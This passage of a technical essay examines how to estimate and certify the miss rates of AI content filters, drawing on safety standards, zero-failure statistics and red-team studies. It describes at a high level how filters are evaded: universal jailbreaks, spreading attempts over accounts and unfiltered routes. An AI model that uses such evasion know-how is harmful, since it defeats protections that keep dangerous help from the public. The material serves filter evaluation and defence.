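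Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because researchers could observe enough breaches of them to study. A filter against nerve agents needs far more security, and the better it works, the fewer breaches there are from which to learn how much effort the next one will take. For such a filter, an effort figure is most useful when it reveals a weakness. A universal jailbreak found in ten minutes is strong evidence that the filter is weak, while 4,720 hours without one is moderate evidence that it is strong.

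### After the first success

The effort needed for a first breach is a poor guide to the effort needed for a second. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that some vulnerabilities allow many more breaches with little extra work. The 10-minute result in AISI's report is an example, because the red team only had to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. Whoever discovered it may have worked for weeks, but later attackers did not have to repeat that work.

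The invented service receives 100 harmful requests a day, and its filter misses one. Suppose someone finds a method that always gets past the filter and shares it with 50 people, who each use it to send 20 harmful requests a day. The filter now misses 1,001 of 1,100 harmful requests a day, so its miss rate has risen from 1% to 91% even though the filter hasn't changed. About 1,000 extra harmful requests get through if the operator repairs the weakness in a day, and about 30,000 if the repair takes a month. The time to repair matters more here than the original miss rate or the effort it took to find the method.

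Defenders make the same point. Anthropic argues that its public test was easier than a real attack because it left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the filter, investigate them and update the classifiers. The red-team figures make early detection plausible, because an attacker who needs thousands of attempts is likely to trigger the filter many times, and Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused. A filter that misses 1% of attempts but exposes the attacker after ten attempts could be safer than one that misses 0.1% and keeps no records.

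Anthropic also told the attackers which answers were detailed enough to pass. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were right, which is slow and dangerous. Answers obtained through an attack may also be worse than the model's normal answers. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with four options each, it answered 74.2% correctly in normal use but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of a type that had beaten the earlier filter. Guessing would score 25%. Some successful attacks therefore make the model much less capable, although the gap between the two results suggests that a better attack might reduce its accuracy only slightly.

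These are good arguments for monitoring and quick repair, but the red-team studies measured neither. Nobody can tell from the published figures how many attempts an attacker could make before Anthropic noticed, or how long a repair would take. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts or practise on another service. Repairs need testing too. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's attack, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

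None of these defences helps once a company has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Users can switch off any separate filter, and the company cannot ban them or patch their copies. AISI found that attacks on such models took much less time than attacks on well-defended closed ones.

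## The case against any failure figure for a learned filter

Miss rates, hourly rates and hours of attack all treat a filter's failures as events to count. Many safety engineers think this is the wrong way to judge software. A classifier does not fail from wear, as a valve does. If it passes a harmful request today, it would have passed the same request on the day its developers finished it, and so would every copy. On this view, a miss is a design flaw, and engineers should judge a filter's safety by how carefully people built and checked it.

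### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures, which happen when a part degrades, and systematic failures, which are "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, repeats this definition. Hardware can fail in both ways, but IEC 61508 treats every software failure as systematic.

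A spare valve helps in a plant because valves of the same type seize at different times. Copies of a classifier all have the same flaws, so running it on 100 servers protects against a broken server but not against a misjudgement. Testing all 100 copies also reveals no more about misjudgements than testing one.

For software, IEC therefore relies on *systematic capability*, a grade from 1 to 4 of confidence that the developers have dealt with systematic faults. Software for a SIL 2 function normally needs systematic capability 2. In the draft of its new Part 3, on software, IEC grades the methods for avoiding and controlling faults by the capability required. A higher grade requires more rigorous methods, not a lower measured failure rate, so a developer can meet the software requirements for SIL 2 without measuring how often the program fails.

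The standard is not entirely consistent in how it treats software failure. It defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety function satisfactorily, and software safety integrity as the part of safety integrity that relates to systematic failures caused by software. These definitions assume that software has some probability of failing, even though the standard relies on development methods instead of measuring that probability.

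That substitution works best when people can see how a program's design produces its behaviour. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of automatic braking. In conventional software, a designer decides how the car responds to its radar and speed, and a colleague can review that decision in the code. In a learned system, nobody has made that decision explicitly. Likewise, nobody has explicitly decided how a learned filter should respond to a new kind of coded request.

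Even a careful training process may not determine how the resulting filter behaves. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) cites research that found neural networks whose decisions depended on the order of their training data. Two teams could follow the same documented procedure with the same examples and produce filters that miss different requests. Checking the procedure would not reveal the difference, but testing the filters might.

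### Aviation and military standards

Critics of failure figures for software often cite the aviation standard DO-178C, published in 2011. Lohn quotes its statement that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that no agreed way exists to calculate a failure rate for design errors. The industry relies instead on development processes with specific activities for finding and removing these errors. Developers have to do more when a failure would have more serious consequences.

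Aviation's record is the best evidence for this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They blame the accidents that have happened on the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight control software, for example, engineers had not dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

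This success may not carry over to content filters. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such assurance generally depends on understanding well how the software works, which is seldom possible for learned behaviour. Some of aviation's checks would also reveal much less about a filter. For example, DO-178C includes structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code the tests run. In many neural classifiers, a single request runs nearly all the code, so a tester could reach almost complete coverage and still know very little about which requests the filter misses.

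The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a system safety standard for military equipment, takes a similar position. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, quotes the standard as saying that the chance of one software function failing is hard to determine and "cannot be based on historical data", because software is generally specific to one application. The standard dates from 2012, and the current version, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), incorporates one set of changes.

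The military standard assigns each software function a *level of rigor* instead of a failure probability. This is the depth and breadth of analysis and checking the function needs, and it depends on how much control the software has and how severe an accident could be. A filter that blocks answers without human involvement has a lot of control. If its function is to stop help with nerve agents, the severity is "catastrophic", the category that includes deaths, so it would need very thorough checking. A function that blocks mild insults would need much less.

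Neither standard rules out numbers altogether. DO-178C rejects quantifying software errors *in the same way* as hardware failures. The *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, shows that DO-178C discusses software reliability models under "Alternative Methods", so a developer who relied on one would at best be departing from the usual method. For hazards in general, the Department of Defense prefers representative frequency data, when available, to qualitative analysis.

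The military objection to historical data is also weaker for a busy filter. A missile's software may be used in combat only once, and the record of another missile's software is a poor substitute. The invented service's filter receives 3,000 harmful requests in 30 days, so it soon has its own history. But nobody knows which exchanges were misses until someone reliable has checked them.

### How the standards now classify AI

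Functional safety standards have been slow to deal with learned software. According to ISO/IEC, the mature standards do not cover the use of AI, and some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, but Ladkin notes that courts also treat such documents as guidance on how the profession views its practice.

TR 5469 classifies AI by *usage level* and *technology class*. The usage level depends on the technology's final impact on the system. A filter that blocks answers itself has more impact than one that only marks them for human review. The technology class, from I to III, depends on whether the technology can comply with existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC combine the two in a qualitative ranking of risk.

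Part 1 of the draft third edition of IEC 61508, which is still open for voting, would apply the standard on its own to class I software, but to class II only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not list class III as covered. In effect, the usual methods are enough for class I, class II needs additional ones, and even those are not enough for class III.

The drafts disagree, though. In Part 3, IEC lists all three classes as covered and does not mention any extra condition for class II:

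| Technology class | Draft Part 1, general requirements | Draft Part 3, software |
|---|---|---|
| I | Covered | Covered |
| II | Covered with TS 22440 | Covered |
| III | Not listed | Covered |

This looks more like unfinished drafting than a decision to admit class III. The two parts also give different clause numbers for the class definitions. Part 3 applies only to software in systems within the scope of Parts 1 and 2, so the narrower wording of Part 1 should probably prevail if neither text changes.

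The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is also unfinished. It has the same title as TR 5469, and the draft of IEC 61508 refers to Part 1 of the series for details of the classes. Part 3, which will contain examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A supplier therefore cannot yet rely on settled rules for class II.

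### Which class a content filter belongs to

A filter that only blocks a written list of phrases would probably be class I, because its rules are its specification and a reviewer can read all of them. A neural filter is different because its behaviour comes mainly from examples. Even Anthropic's linear probe, a simple calculation, depends on numbers inside a language model, and no designer specified what those numbers mean.

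A neural filter belongs in class II if additional methods can make up for this, and in class III if they can't. A supplier could argue for class II with a detailed written policy, tests for each type of harm, red-team attacks and monitoring in use. The argument is most plausible for a narrow function, such as blocking instructions for making a short list of chemical weapons. It is much weaker for a filter on a general chatbot, which may receive any text in any language, including requests designed to defeat the filter. ISO/IEC list the lack of an advance specification and limited test coverage among the problems of checking AI, and both apply here. Until someone shows that the additional methods work for such a filter, class III seems the safer assumption.

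Under draft Part 1, a supplier of a class III filter could not claim a SIL for the classifier. IEC does allow SILs to be applied to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could truthfully advertise servers that meet the hardware requirements for SIL 2, and a careless buyer might think the rating covered the classifier's decisions. The draft also rules out a final SIL statement for only part of a safety function, so a company that sells a classifier for others to build into their services could not claim one for the classifier alone.

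Some filters might fall outside the standard whatever their class. The draft excludes a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own if the performance it needs is below SIL 1. The invented hazard analysis in the section on hourly rates allowed 100 misses a year, which is over a thousand times the SIL 1 ceiling, so the standard would not cover that filter if it were the only protection. IEC's definition of harm includes injury, damage to health and damage to property or the environment, so a function that blocks mild insults may not count as a safety function.

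### Can a deterministic filter fail at random?

Ladkin replies that a deterministic program still fails at random when its inputs arrive at random. Suppose a filter always misses the same 37 of the 1,000 possible harmful requests. If the next request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance of a miss is 3.7%.

This answers the claim that statistics has no place in software safety, but only if the source of requests is stable. The miss rate would rise to 100% if people sent only the 37 requests that get through, and fall to zero if they stopped sending them. The filter's design determines which requests it misses, but its users determine how often those requests arrive. Ladkin accepts a version of this point in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, where he finds that the failure rate over a period of time depends on how demands arrive.

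Hardware failure figures also depend on stable conditions. A valve that rarely seizes in a dry climate may corrode quickly beside the sea, so its failure rate applies only to conditions like those in which engineers measured it. Filters differ mainly in that attackers search for their weak points. A miss rate is therefore most defensible for ordinary users, whose requests may change slowly, and least defensible for determined attackers.

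A failure figure can remain useful when the source of requests changes slightly. Lohn found that the performance of several learned systems fell gradually as their inputs became less like the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans. These experiments are old, and the decline may not be gradual when attackers choose the inputs. Still, the results are a reason to measure how quickly a filter's miss rate rises as requests change.

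Updates also make a failure figure unstable, because a corrected program is a new program. If an operator retrains the hypothetical filter every week, each version receives about 700 harmful requests and misses about seven. Even if the operator counted these perfectly, it would have only a rough estimate of each version's failure rate by the time the next version replaced it. Pooling the results would help only if there were evidence that the versions behave alike.

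Engineers have used statistical methods on learned systems despite these problems. According to a 2010 paper on neural flight controllers that Ladkin cites, the approach at the time was Monte Carlo simulation, which tests a system in a large number of randomly generated situations. Ladkin considers statistical evaluation of safety-related software possible in theory but still controversial. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also has a section on design with statistical evaluation. The systematic nature of a failure is therefore not enough reason to refuse a figure, but a figure means very little without a stated source of requests.

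### A safety case instead of a figure

Someone who rejects failure figures still has to decide whether a filter is good enough. One alternative is a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a demanding form called Assurance 2.0. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones that together imply it and supports each with evidence. Reviewers record their doubts as "defeaters", and the developer has to refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk.

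For a filter against help with nerve agents, the smaller claims might include these:

- The written policy covers all the requests that could give useful help.
- The classifier recognises such requests and answers, including disguised ones.
- The service withholds the text until the classifier has judged it.
- The filter runs on every route into the model.

A miss rate covers only the classifier's part of this list. A safety case that required evidence that the filter ran on every route might have exposed the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's human feedback platforms.

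Considering the whole service also matches practice in aviation. The US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software on its own, because the same program can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

A safety case still requires an estimate of the miss rate. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a safety case to include judgements of how safe the system is and how confident one can be in that assessment. The judgement of safety can be in words, such as "not expected to occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type", but even then it limits how often the failure may happen.

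A similar statement about a filter can be turned into a number. Suppose an operator concludes in a safety case that no nerve-agent request is likely to get past the filter during the service's three-year run. If one such request arrives each day, the filter will receive 1,095. To expect less than one miss, the operator must believe that the miss rate is below about 0.09%, and leaving that figure out of the safety case only makes the belief harder to check.

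Bloomfield and Rushby think that black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming provide very low confidence in a system. They distinguish what a test measured from the useful claim one wants to make. For a filter, the measurement might be "it blocked 999 of 1,000 test requests" and the claim "it will block nearly all the requests it receives". Inferring the claim from the measurement requires a theory of how the test relates to real use, and they argue that AI evaluation lacks such theories. Unlike a percentage alone, a safety case at least makes this gap visible.

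### A simple check around the learned filter

Another option is to put a conventional program, which people can check thoroughly, around the learned one. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a guard and recommend it when a result is difficult to produce but easy to check. A content filter already guards a language model, but recognising a harmful answer can be nearly as hard as writing a harmless one.

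A simple guard can still prevent some failures, for example by releasing text only after the classifier has returned a valid verdict on it. This takes little code, and engineers could develop it by the usual methods for class I software. A perfect guard would stop requests from going through unchecked during outages, but it would not change the miss rate of the running filter. In the earlier example of a filter with 0.1% downtime and a 0.1% miss rate, it would cut the share of harmful requests that get through from 0.2% to 0.1%.

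A list of forbidden phrases might also catch some of the misjudgements. In the invented mix of requests, blunt requests account for 0.18 percentage points of the 1% miss rate. A list that caught every blunt request but none of the others would reduce the rate to 0.82%. It would also block some harmless chemistry questions. To decide whether the list was worth having, the operator would need to estimate how many harmful requests the filter misses and how many of those the list would catch.

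The guard could also refuse requests that look unlike anything in the filter's training data. Lohn considers such detection useful when a system can fall back to a safe mode, and a filter can do so by refusing or asking a person to decide. But the detector may miss an attack that looks ordinary or stop a harmless request in a rare language. If the detector is itself learned, the argument against failure figures applies to it too.

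A guard removes the need for a miss rate only when it makes the learned filter unnecessary for safety. For example, a bank could restrict its assistant to a list of answers its staff have approved. A short program can check each answer against the list, so nobody has to estimate how well a classifier recognises harm. A general chatbot cannot work this way because its users expect answers that nobody has approved in advance.

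## How much testing a stated figure needs

A supplier has to test its filter on harmful requests before stating a miss rate, and a lower rate takes more tests to support. The calculation is simplest when the filter blocks every request in the test.

### When a test finds no misses

A filter with a miss rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of blocking *n* independent harmful requests in a row. With a miss rate of 1%, it would block 100 in a row 37% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. By convention, testers claim 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* if a filter with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a run:

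(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small *p*, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The condition therefore becomes np ≥ 3, so a clean run of *n* requests supports the claim that

p < 3 / n

If a filter handles n test requests without a miss, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. For example, 1,000 requests with no misses support a miss rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence, or below 0.46% at 99%.

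Annex D of IEC 61508's Part 7 applies this kind of reasoning to software that already has a record of use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate the failure-free record that would match each SIL. A target of 10⁻ˣ needs 3 × 10ˣ demands or hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ at 99%:

| SIL | Failures per demand | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% | Failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% |
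|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | < 10⁻¹ | 30 | 46 | < 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) | 460,000 |
| 2 | < 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | < 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) | 4.6 million |
| 3 | < 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | < 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) | 46 million |
| 4 | < 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | < 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) | 460 million |

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate rises from 3/n with no misses to about 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two. A supplier whose filter blocked 999 of 1,000 requests can claim only a miss rate below about 0.47%, nearly five times the 0.1% it measured. In an invented example from Zhao, the measured failure rate of 1.8% is under the acceptance limit of 2.5%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance. Twelve failures in 667 tests would give about that failure rate and upper bound.

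95% confidence means that a filter worse than the target would do this well in at most 1 test in 20. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, but strictly, that chance also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

### Conditions for using the formula

Ladkin and Littlewood consider Annex D sparse and sometimes misleading. According to the annex, only people competent in statistics should use its techniques, yet it covers less of the subject than a basic course does. Assessors told Ladkin that many developers simply want to "put in the numbers" from their records and declare their software good enough for SIL 2, 3 or 4.

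In one common case, a client has records of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and claims SIL 3, which needs only 30 million. But it is hard to decide what counts as one trial. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so a trial has to run from start-up to shutdown, and the same sequence of inputs will almost never occur again. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that Annex D still recommends the approach particularly for operating systems. IEC is revising the annex for the third edition, with new wording, explanations and examples.

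Ladkin and Littlewood require an assessor to show that several conditions hold before using the formula:

- The trials are independent, and the probability of failure stays constant.
- The software starts each trial in a known state, with nothing left over from the previous one.
- The inputs have the same distribution in the test as in future use.
- The tester detects every failure and records no false ones.
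- No unnoticed feature of the surroundings affects the results.

They insist that the distributions must be identical, because one rare input can matter. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If the combination never occurs in the test records but sometimes occurs in the new application, the software will fail there despite a perfect record. A universal jailbreak would similarly make a filter with a clean record fail.

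The last condition is also easy to break. Developers assured one team of assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

A filter that judges each request without using earlier ones satisfies the second condition. If a filter reads the whole conversation, each conversation should count as one trial, so a test of 1,000 requests in 100 conversations has only 100 trials.

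### More than a million clean tests

To stay below the SIL 1 ceiling on hourly failures, the hypothetical service's filter would need a miss rate below 2.4 in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 1.25 million harmful test requests without a miss (3 divided by the miss rate), and 99% confidence would take about 1.9 million. At 100 harmful requests a day, the service would need 34 years to receive 1.25 million.

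A laboratory test could be much faster. If one copy of the filter takes a tenth of a second per request, it can judge 1.25 million in about 35 hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explained in 1993 why some systems allow this and others do not. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, and they assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. The expected time until such a test finds a failure depends on how often inputs arrive in real use:

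| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so Butler and Finelli considered its reliability impossible to establish by testing. A content filter is more like systems that receive demands less often, because only harmful requests count as demands, and on the invented service one arrives about every 14 minutes.

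Butler and Finelli also warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. For a filter, the hard part is obtaining 1.25 million realistic harmful requests with correct labels. A person spending one minute on each would need about 20,800 hours, or more than 11 working years.

A filter that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. With a miss rate just under 2.4 in a million, it has only about a 5% chance of handling 1.25 million requests without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it would need a miss rate about 1/28 of the target. A longer test that allows a few misses would fail fewer good filters, but it needs even more requests.

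### How far testing can go

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines what failure-free operation can show when the required failure rate is extremely low. In this analysis, someone who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours. For that person, even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require observing a billion failure-free hours first. Someone who wants the same odds for a million hours but tests for only a thousand must have been nearly that confident before testing.

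Repairing faults as they appear does not remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less.

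Nearly two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. More of the remaining doubt was about whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the procedure for deciding what counts as a failure. They also denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although other writers often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

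According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, while Part 7 acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. One alternative is to avoid depending on a single piece of software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed an assumed failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, which encouraged designers to add separate safeguards. Demonstrating even that figure requires 30,000 tests without a failure, according to the zero-failure formula.

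A target of 2.4 in a million is therefore possible in principle for a fast filter, but its test would have to meet the conditions above. Three common problems can also make a large test much less informative than its size suggests.

### The wrong mix of requests

A test set rarely has the same mix of requests as real traffic. In the invented mix used earlier, the filter misses 0.2% of blunt requests, 5% of those disguised as fiction and 37% of those written in a code. A supplier that tests only blunt requests will measure a miss rate of 0.2% instead of the 1% for the whole mix, and testing ten times as many blunt requests will make it more confident in the wrong figure.

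Goldman and Tsotsos make a similar argument about image collections. The error in measured accuracy depends on the correlation between whether an image gets into the sample and whether the model classifies it correctly. With a correlation of 0.1, a sample containing half of all possible images estimates accuracy no better than a random sample of 100 images.

For a filter with few misses, a much weaker correlation can hide all of them. The invented service receives 36,500 harmful requests a year and misses 365. Suppose testers collect 1,000 of the 36,500 and happen to avoid every miss, perhaps because they take them from the filter's own records of what it blocked. The measured miss rate is zero, yet the correlation between being in the sample and being caught is only 0.017, which nobody could detect from the sample alone.

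The usual remedy is to test each kind of request separately and weight the results. With 1,000 requests of each kind, the filter would miss about 2 blunt, 50 fictional and 370 coded ones. Those misses are 14% of the test set, but weighting each kind's miss rate by its share of real requests (90%, 9% and 1%) gives the correct 1%. A simple random sample would need about 4,900 requests to be as precise as these 3,000.

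The weights make some results affect the estimate far more than others. One extra miss among the blunt requests raises it by 0.09 percentage points, while one among the coded requests raises it by 0.001. This is why Zhao advises checking for extreme weights.

Weighting also relies on assumptions that Goldman and Tsotsos consider hard to satisfy for images. Each group's share must come from a reliable outside source, every item must have some chance of selection, and selection within each group must be close to random. These assumptions are also hard to satisfy for harmful requests, for example when the coded requests in a test all use one well-known cipher.

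### Prompts that resemble each other

Testers often write a few hundred harmful questions and use a language model to produce variants of each. This makes the test set larger but adds less information than its size suggests, because a filter that catches one variant will probably catch the others. Survey statisticians use a formula for this. If a test has *n* prompts in groups of *k*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent prompts is

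n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 200 groups of 10 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 2,000 prompts provide as much information as about 364 independent ones (2,000 / 5.5). If the filter blocks all 2,000, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the miss rate. Using 364 instead raises that limit to 0.82%.

The number 364 is only a rough guide when there are no misses, because the formula was designed to estimate the precision of a measured percentage. The beta-binomial, a common model of clustered failures, gives the equivalent of about 590 prompts and a limit of 0.5%. If the variants in each group always succeeded or failed together, the test would have only 200 independent prompts and the limit would be 1.5%.

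Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between test results can in the worst case lead to dangerously optimistic claims. If the test produces enough misses, a supplier can estimate the correlation by checking how often variants of the same question fail together. A test with no misses gives no such estimate, so the supplier must assume a value or count each group of variants as a single trial.

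Variants of a question are still useful. Angell and colleagues (discussed below) found that harmless changes in wording can alter a model's chance of giving a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a fixed budget, though, new questions usually add more information than more variants.

### A judge that makes mistakes

Someone or something has to decide whether each result is a miss. If this judge wrongly records a miss for a share *b* of correct results and overlooks a share *a* of real misses, a true miss rate of *m* produces a measured rate of

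q = m × (1 − a) + (1 − m) × b

Suppose the true miss rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches every real miss but also wrongly records one in 1% of the other cases. The measured rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A test of 100,000 requests would record about 1,100 misses, of which only 100 would be real. Such errors can occur when someone mislabels a harmless request as harmful and the filter correctly lets it through.

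The judge can also make the opposite error and overlook real misses, which makes the filter look better than it is. If the judge overlooks half of them, a test with no recorded misses supports an upper limit of 6/n on the miss rate instead of 3/n.

If *a* and *b* are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

m = (q − b) / (1 − a − b)

This correction works poorly when misses are much rarer than the judge's mistakes. If *b* is only known to be between 0.9% and 1.1%, the corrected miss rate in the example could be anything from zero to 0.2%. Measuring *b* even that precisely would require experts to check about 38,000 correct results.

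Having experts check all 1,100 recorded misses would be cheaper and would remove most of the false ones. They would also need to check a random sample of the remaining results, because the first check cannot reveal misses the judge overlooked. Using several language models as judges does not replace these audits because, as Zhao points out, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

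### Using prior evidence

The zero-failure formula does not account for anything the supplier knew before the test. Bayesian methods combine the test results with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing the assessor's beliefs before seeing them. Their weakness is that an optimistic assessor can choose an optimistic prior.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* limits that freedom. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the worst result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the approach and extends it to tests that are not independent.

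In a simple case, an assessor is 80% confident that a filter's miss rate is at most 0.01% and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%. The worst prior puts the 80% exactly at 0.01% and the other 20% just above 0.1%. After *n* clean tests, the odds in favour of the claim are

(0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 1,730 clean tests instead of the 3,000 required by the standard formula. An assessor who starts at only 50% needs about 3,270.

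The saving depends on a good reason for the initial 80%. Success with earlier filters is one possible reason, but Littlewood and Strigini show that past successes raise confidence slowly. If *n* products developed by the same method all met their target, someone with no other information should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own. Ten successes give 92%, provided that the products are really alike and that someone reliably confirmed each success.

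*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates worst-case probabilities that software will continue to operate without failure. An operator may find such a probability more useful than a limit on the miss rate, since it gives the chance of handling the next year's harmful requests without a miss.

### Estimating rare failures from small samples

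Some recent methods try to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. They mostly concern a language model's harmful answers, and they rely on the model being able to give a different answer each time it receives the same request.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test request's probability of producing a harmful answer. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, plotted on a transformed scale, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. From 900 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value.

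A factor of ten is large here because it spans a whole safety integrity level (SIL) band. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and the misuse experiments used attackers who did not adapt. The forecast depends on only ten requests, so a slightly different test set can change it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of an answer. They can then estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples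 from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

Their results also show that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

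*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, if an event takes six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 given the previous ones, its probability is 1 in a million.

These methods do not apply directly to a classifier that gives a fixed request the same verdict every time. They are better suited to a filter that checks answers. A tester could count an answer as a failure only if it is harmful and the filter passes it, then use importance sampling to estimate how often that happens. The tester would need access to the internals of the model that generates the answers, which suppliers of filters for other companies' models may not have.

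One could also extrapolate from a filter's risk scores. If many harmful requests score just above the blocking threshold, some untested ones probably score below it. This would be a new use of the forecasting method, and someone would have to check its accuracy on a larger test first.

Judge error also matters more as failures become rarer. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a judge that wrongly records a failure in 1 of every 10,000 answers doubles the estimate. The statistical method can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but it cannot correct the judge's errors.

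### Learning from live traffic

Live traffic has the right mix of requests by definition, and a busy service has plenty of it. But an operator who examines only blocked requests can find false alarms but not misses.

On the invented service, such an operator would find 2,970 correctly blocked harmful requests in 30 days and no known misses. Putting those numbers into the zero-failure formula gives a miss rate below 0.1%. The actual miss rate was 1%, because 30 harmful requests got through. User complaints would reveal few of these misses, because people who wanted the harmful answer are unlikely to report it.

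The operator therefore needs to sample requests that the filter passed, but misses on this service are too rare for people to find by reading at random. Even after finding no misses in a sample of 30 million, the operator could conclude only that fewer than 1 in 10 million requests are misses, at 95% confidence.

A slower, more accurate automated judge could check all the traffic the filter passed and send suspicious exchanges to human reviewers. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless exchanges, the reviewers would receive about 1,000 a day, perhaps including the one real miss, and could feasibly check them all. The number of misses they found would still be a lower limit on the true number, because the judge may overlook the same disguised requests as the filter.

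To estimate what the judge overlooks, the operator could add known harmful requests to the traffic and count how many the filter and the judge each catch. This gives a reliable estimate only for the kinds of request that the testers thought to add. Checking a small random sample of everything else is still worthwhile, since it might reveal a common kind of miss that nobody expected.

### When earlier evidence expires

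A test result applies to one version of the filter, one policy and one mix of requests. For Zhao, the tested version also includes the underlying model, its instructions, its generation settings and the routing of requests. The tester should record the judge's version separately, because a new judge can change the measured miss rate even if the service stays the same.

What the supplier must repeat depends on the change:

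| Change | What remains useful | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Test requests and labels, if kept out of the training | All verdicts |
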